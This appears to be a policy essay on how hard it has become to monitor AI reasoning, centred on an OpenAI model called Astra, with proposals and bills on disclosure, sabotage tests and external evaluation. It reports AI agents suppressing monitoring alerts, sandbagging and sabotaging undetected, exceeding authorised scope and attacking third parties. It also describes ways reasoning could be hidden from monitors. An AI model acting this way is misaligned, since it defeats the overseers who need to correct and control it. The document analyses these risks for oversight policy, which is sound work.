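An agent's chain of thought is not always easy to read. In a later report about agents that had suppressed monitoring alerts, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original chains of thought. Davies and Bearman presume the company expected readers to struggle with the originals.

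### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and disclosed the "substantial decrease" in its monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also rates Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

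Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Adler had already objected to Astra's reported architecture. Other critics focused on the monitoring results. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reading the chain of thought will very probably no longer do what developers now use it for. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Tomek Korbak was one of the louder voices of concern inside OpenAI. Korbak had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the same paper.

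OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability and published the results, as that paper had asked developers to do. Outsiders cannot tell how much the results affected the decision, because the paper set no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model.

OpenAI says in its defence that it relies mainly on making models well behaved and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether the model went beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

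The UK AI Security Institute found the reverse in a similar test, which put models in a simulation where they could attack parties outside the assignment. Financial Express reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not on the list was out of scope. Perhaps OpenAI's test marked the boundary more clearly. Either way, a score of 0% on one test is weak evidence of how Astra behaves where the boundary is vague, and a hospital's instructions to its agent are likely to be vague in places.

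In the British runs, Astra often stated its task's limits in its reasoning and then exceeded them, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had good evidence of a violation. Astra's chain of thought is less reliable than Sol's but still worth reading.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every use of Astra in which customers let the model use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It added an evaluation that models must pass before employees can use them. These measures would have helped in July, when nobody was watching the agents. They help less with a model that can leave its plans out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI accepts that it needs other ways to examine models besides reading that reasoning. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

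### What has made OpenAI hold back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI could make that decision from the model's behaviour in the tests, without having to read its reasoning.

The decision and the release of GPT-6 Astra together suggest that OpenAI has an unwritten policy of withholding models that behave badly in tests, and of releasing models that behave well but have become harder to monitor, with added monitors. Two cases are weak evidence, but if this is the policy, it could miss a model that recognises tests and keeps its plans out of its chain of thought. Such a model would behave well in the tests and could then evade the monitors.

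OpenAI has also stopped work on models that were already running. In late September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, again in response to the actions of agents, which had got past its controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to keep the pause in place until independent oversight exists.

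Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that people can't monitor, Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and has proposed holding back model progress until people have more reliable ways to supervise the models. Outsiders could hold a company to such a limit only if they knew what the company would measure, which result would be too low, and who would decide.

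Pachocki would use perplexity as part of the measurement. A limit on perplexity would restrict how capable models become, and OpenAI's own research links better text prediction to harder monitoring. But two models with the same perplexity can differ a lot in how much of their reasoning they write down, for example if only one loops its layers. OpenAI could make a more direct promise not to train a larger model while its monitors score below, say, 0.8 on its g-mean² measure for the current one. If it had published such a threshold before September, anyone could have checked whether Astra had crossed it.

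Someone would also have to judge when supervision had become reliable enough to resume. If OpenAI were the judge, the company with the most to lose from a longer wait would be making the decision.

A developer can also abandon a promise with a clear condition when keeping it would weaken its competitive position. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This change made the competition argument part of company policy. The old promise covered safeguards in general and didn't mention whether people could follow a model's reasoning, but a promise about legibility would come under the same pressure.

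### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have disclosed

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, found monitoring its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models", though it described the chain of thought as still legible and free of spontaneous attempts to hide anything. Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning once the researchers allowed for length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than an earlier Mythos model. Davies and Bearman collected all of these statements from the companies' safety reports.

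If three companies with different designs all report some difficulty, Astra's architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But each company uses its own tests, so nobody can tell from these reports which model is hardest to monitor, or by how much.

Davies and Bearman checked what the three developers had published up to mid-October. They looked for five kinds of disclosure. The first was whether qualified outsiders can read a model's raw chain of thought and check the relevant facts about its architecture, and the rest were the four indicators of how well monitoring works. They found that all three developers had fully disclosed how much the reasoning helps a monitor and had disclosed everything else only in part.

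Davies and Bearman consider Astra a useful test of disclosure. OpenAI disclosed its figures in full and drew heavy criticism for them, but still released the model. They conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### Four proposals for stricter rules

Davies and Bearman want developers to report all five things with every major model or every quarter. They want several tests for faithfulness because no single test catches every failure. One test checks for hidden messages by rewording the reasoning. If the hospital's agent wrote "the disk is nearly full", researchers would replace the sentence with "little space remains on the disk" and let the agent continue. If the agent then did its job worse, the original wording had affected its work in a way that an ordinary reader could not see.

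They deliberately leave the choice of tests to developers. This makes the rules harder to game and lets better tests replace old ones. But it also preserves the problem they complain about, because companies that choose different tests will keep producing figures that nobody can compare. Requiring a few tests and letting developers choose the rest would probably work better.

Redwood Research wants the decision made earlier, while a developer is still choosing an architecture. Each company would have the depth of its models checked and would publish a policy stating which designs could allow much more reasoning without text, what evidence would show that such a design was harmless, and how the company would trade performance against monitorability. Companies would also disclose roughly what share of their research goes into these designs. Redwood includes systems in which agents share activations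 with each other, a version of Schmidt's private language with no text for anyone to see.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the think tank IAPS, argue that the strength of the rule should depend on the monitorability tax, meaning how much developers give up by keeping reasoning legible. A voluntary agreement between companies might hold if the tax is small, but preserving legible reasoning would probably take national laws or an agreement between governments if it is large. Either way, they advise governments to build ways to check compliance now. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next architectures, in case the effort to keep the present ones fails.

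Unlike these three, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a proposal on an online forum, would keep a model out of use if it scored badly. Under the proposal, developers would agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it.

The test measures whether an agent could do harm unnoticed, not whether it would try. Researchers might ask the hospital's agent to move a database to a new server and secretly corrupt the backups while doing so, and they would help it succeed as best they could. A monitor of about the same ability would watch, using the methods the developer uses in practice, including readings of the agent's activations. If the agent corrupted the backups unnoticed, the developer could not use it.

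A developer that failed could improve its monitors or undo whatever made the model harder to read, so people who distrust written reasoning and people who rely on it could both accept the rule. It comes closer than the other three to withholding a system until people can oversee it. Because it covers internal use, it would apply to agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

One commenter on the forum accepts the aim but doubts that a company would follow the rule once it had a finished model. By then the company has spent a fortune on training, and everybody involved wants to use the result. The commenter expects them to argue about how much help the model should have had, or whether an improved monitor is now good enough, and to decide in most cases to use the model. The commenter also points out that such tests cover only the kinds of sabotage people have thought of, whereas a chain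 of thought sometimes reveals things nobody was looking for.

Its best argument is that evidence against a more opaque architecture may appear only after a developer has come to depend on it. Suppose monitors catch 95% of sabotage by an ordinary model, and the figure falls by one percentage point with each generation. A new, more opaque architecture also starts at 95% but loses five points each time. The first model of the new kind passes easily, with no evidence against it. Three generations later the figures are 92% and 80%, but by then the developer has built everything around the new design.

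The proposal's answer is that a design is easier to get withdrawn when there is evidence that it does harm. That is probably true only when the harm is immediate rather than gradual. A developer could combine the two approaches by ruling out architectures above a certain opaque serial depth before training, then running the sabotage test on whatever it does train. Another participant notes that an architecture's depth has a precise mathematical definition, which makes it easier to write into a rule than a general demand for monitorability.

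| Proposal | When it applies | Evidence | Who checks | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Bearman | Each major model, or each quarter | Five disclosures about the chain of thought | Outsiders with access to the raw reasoning | The public finds out |
| Redwood Research | Regularly, including prototypes | Depth, stress tests and a published policy | Independent experts | The public finds out, perhaps before release |
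| Delaney and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Tests of monitorability, with means of verification | Companies or governments | Depends on the agreement |
| The forum proposal | Before internal use | Attempts at sabotage under a monitor | The developer, at least at first | The developer does not use the model |

### What laws and bills would require

Under the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, Constantin reports, monitorability results go to the AI Office, which supervises such models and has some authority to act. But the duty to report does not require developers to stop, so a developer could honestly report a steep decline in monitorability and still release the model.

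American legislators have mostly acted by writing letters. On 10 September Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, an article by the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, he asked which risk standards Astra had met before its release and whether similar incidents had followed the attack on Hugging Face. He asked OpenAI to send technical information to three federal agencies and to reply by 17 September. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were safe enough to monitor.

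Among officials' demands, this one is the closest to the question of whether to shut off systems that people can't follow. Under it, a developer would have to show that its system can be monitored or else withdraw it. The demand doesn't specify how much monitorability is enough, and a senator's letter cannot compel a company to withdraw anything. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesman replied to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

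If passed, the AI Kill Switch Act would legally require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

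Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains when the government could order a developer to use a kill switch. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give that order if unintended behaviour by an AI system had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Other grounds include sabotaging an instruction to shut down, pursuing a goal the developer never intended, and concealing abilities or actions from monitoring systems. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have the company disable one ability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect it afterwards.

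Anadolu's list of grounds does not include illegible reasoning. If the hospital's agent disguised a deletion to get it past a monitor, that might count as concealing an action. But if its developer had built it to reason in its activations, leaving the monitor nothing to read, it would be odd to say that the agent had concealed something. The bill would apply to a system that misleads its overseers, but might not apply if they just cannot follow its reasoning.

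The bill would also cover only technology that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased prototype earns nothing, so the bill might not cover the agents most like those in the July attack, depending on how a court read the definitions.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a much broader bill in September, with Greg Casar as its House sponsor. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In support of the bill, Sanders argued that the heads of the companies admit they "do not fully understand the technology", but the pause would end once the rules were set, even if nobody understood the systems any better.

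OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calling for the rules to be "capability-based". Under such rules, the duties that apply to a model would depend on what it can do. Two equally capable models would presumably face the same requirements even if people could read the reasoning of only one, unless the assessments also covered monitorability.

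California has not waited for new rules. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can hold a company accountable for harm its systems have already done, but it comes too late to prevent that harm.

### Letting outsiders look

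Most of these proposals need someone outside the company who can check its claims. OpenAI first tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

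OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Developers have a reason for such terms, since an evaluator who has seen their designs might later take them to a rival. But readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing.

On 12 September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. By the end of October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about its architectures to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three had warned colleagues about designs that could make models harder to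 understand. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

The agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are more limited than Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
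| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment matters most for legibility, because one of the four claims it will assess is that if a model had reasoned about undermining its developers, people could have detected that reasoning. Until now, outsiders have relied largely on OpenAI's own tests of this claim. Zvi, who welcomes the agreements as a first step, quotes Apollo's terms, which are a clear improvement on those of the summer. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding merely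 because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Conversations with employees are more restricted. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who had seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outsider might say nothing.

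Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems nobody thought to mention. Zvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

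Anthropic has offered METR access closer to an employee's, including office space and internal tools. It tells staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, where it considers the risk of leaks too high. It has said it would generally try to share such details when they are highly relevant to assessing a risk. An evaluator without these details could still use Redwood's method to work out from employee interviews how much a model can compute without writing anything down, provided the employees felt free to talk.
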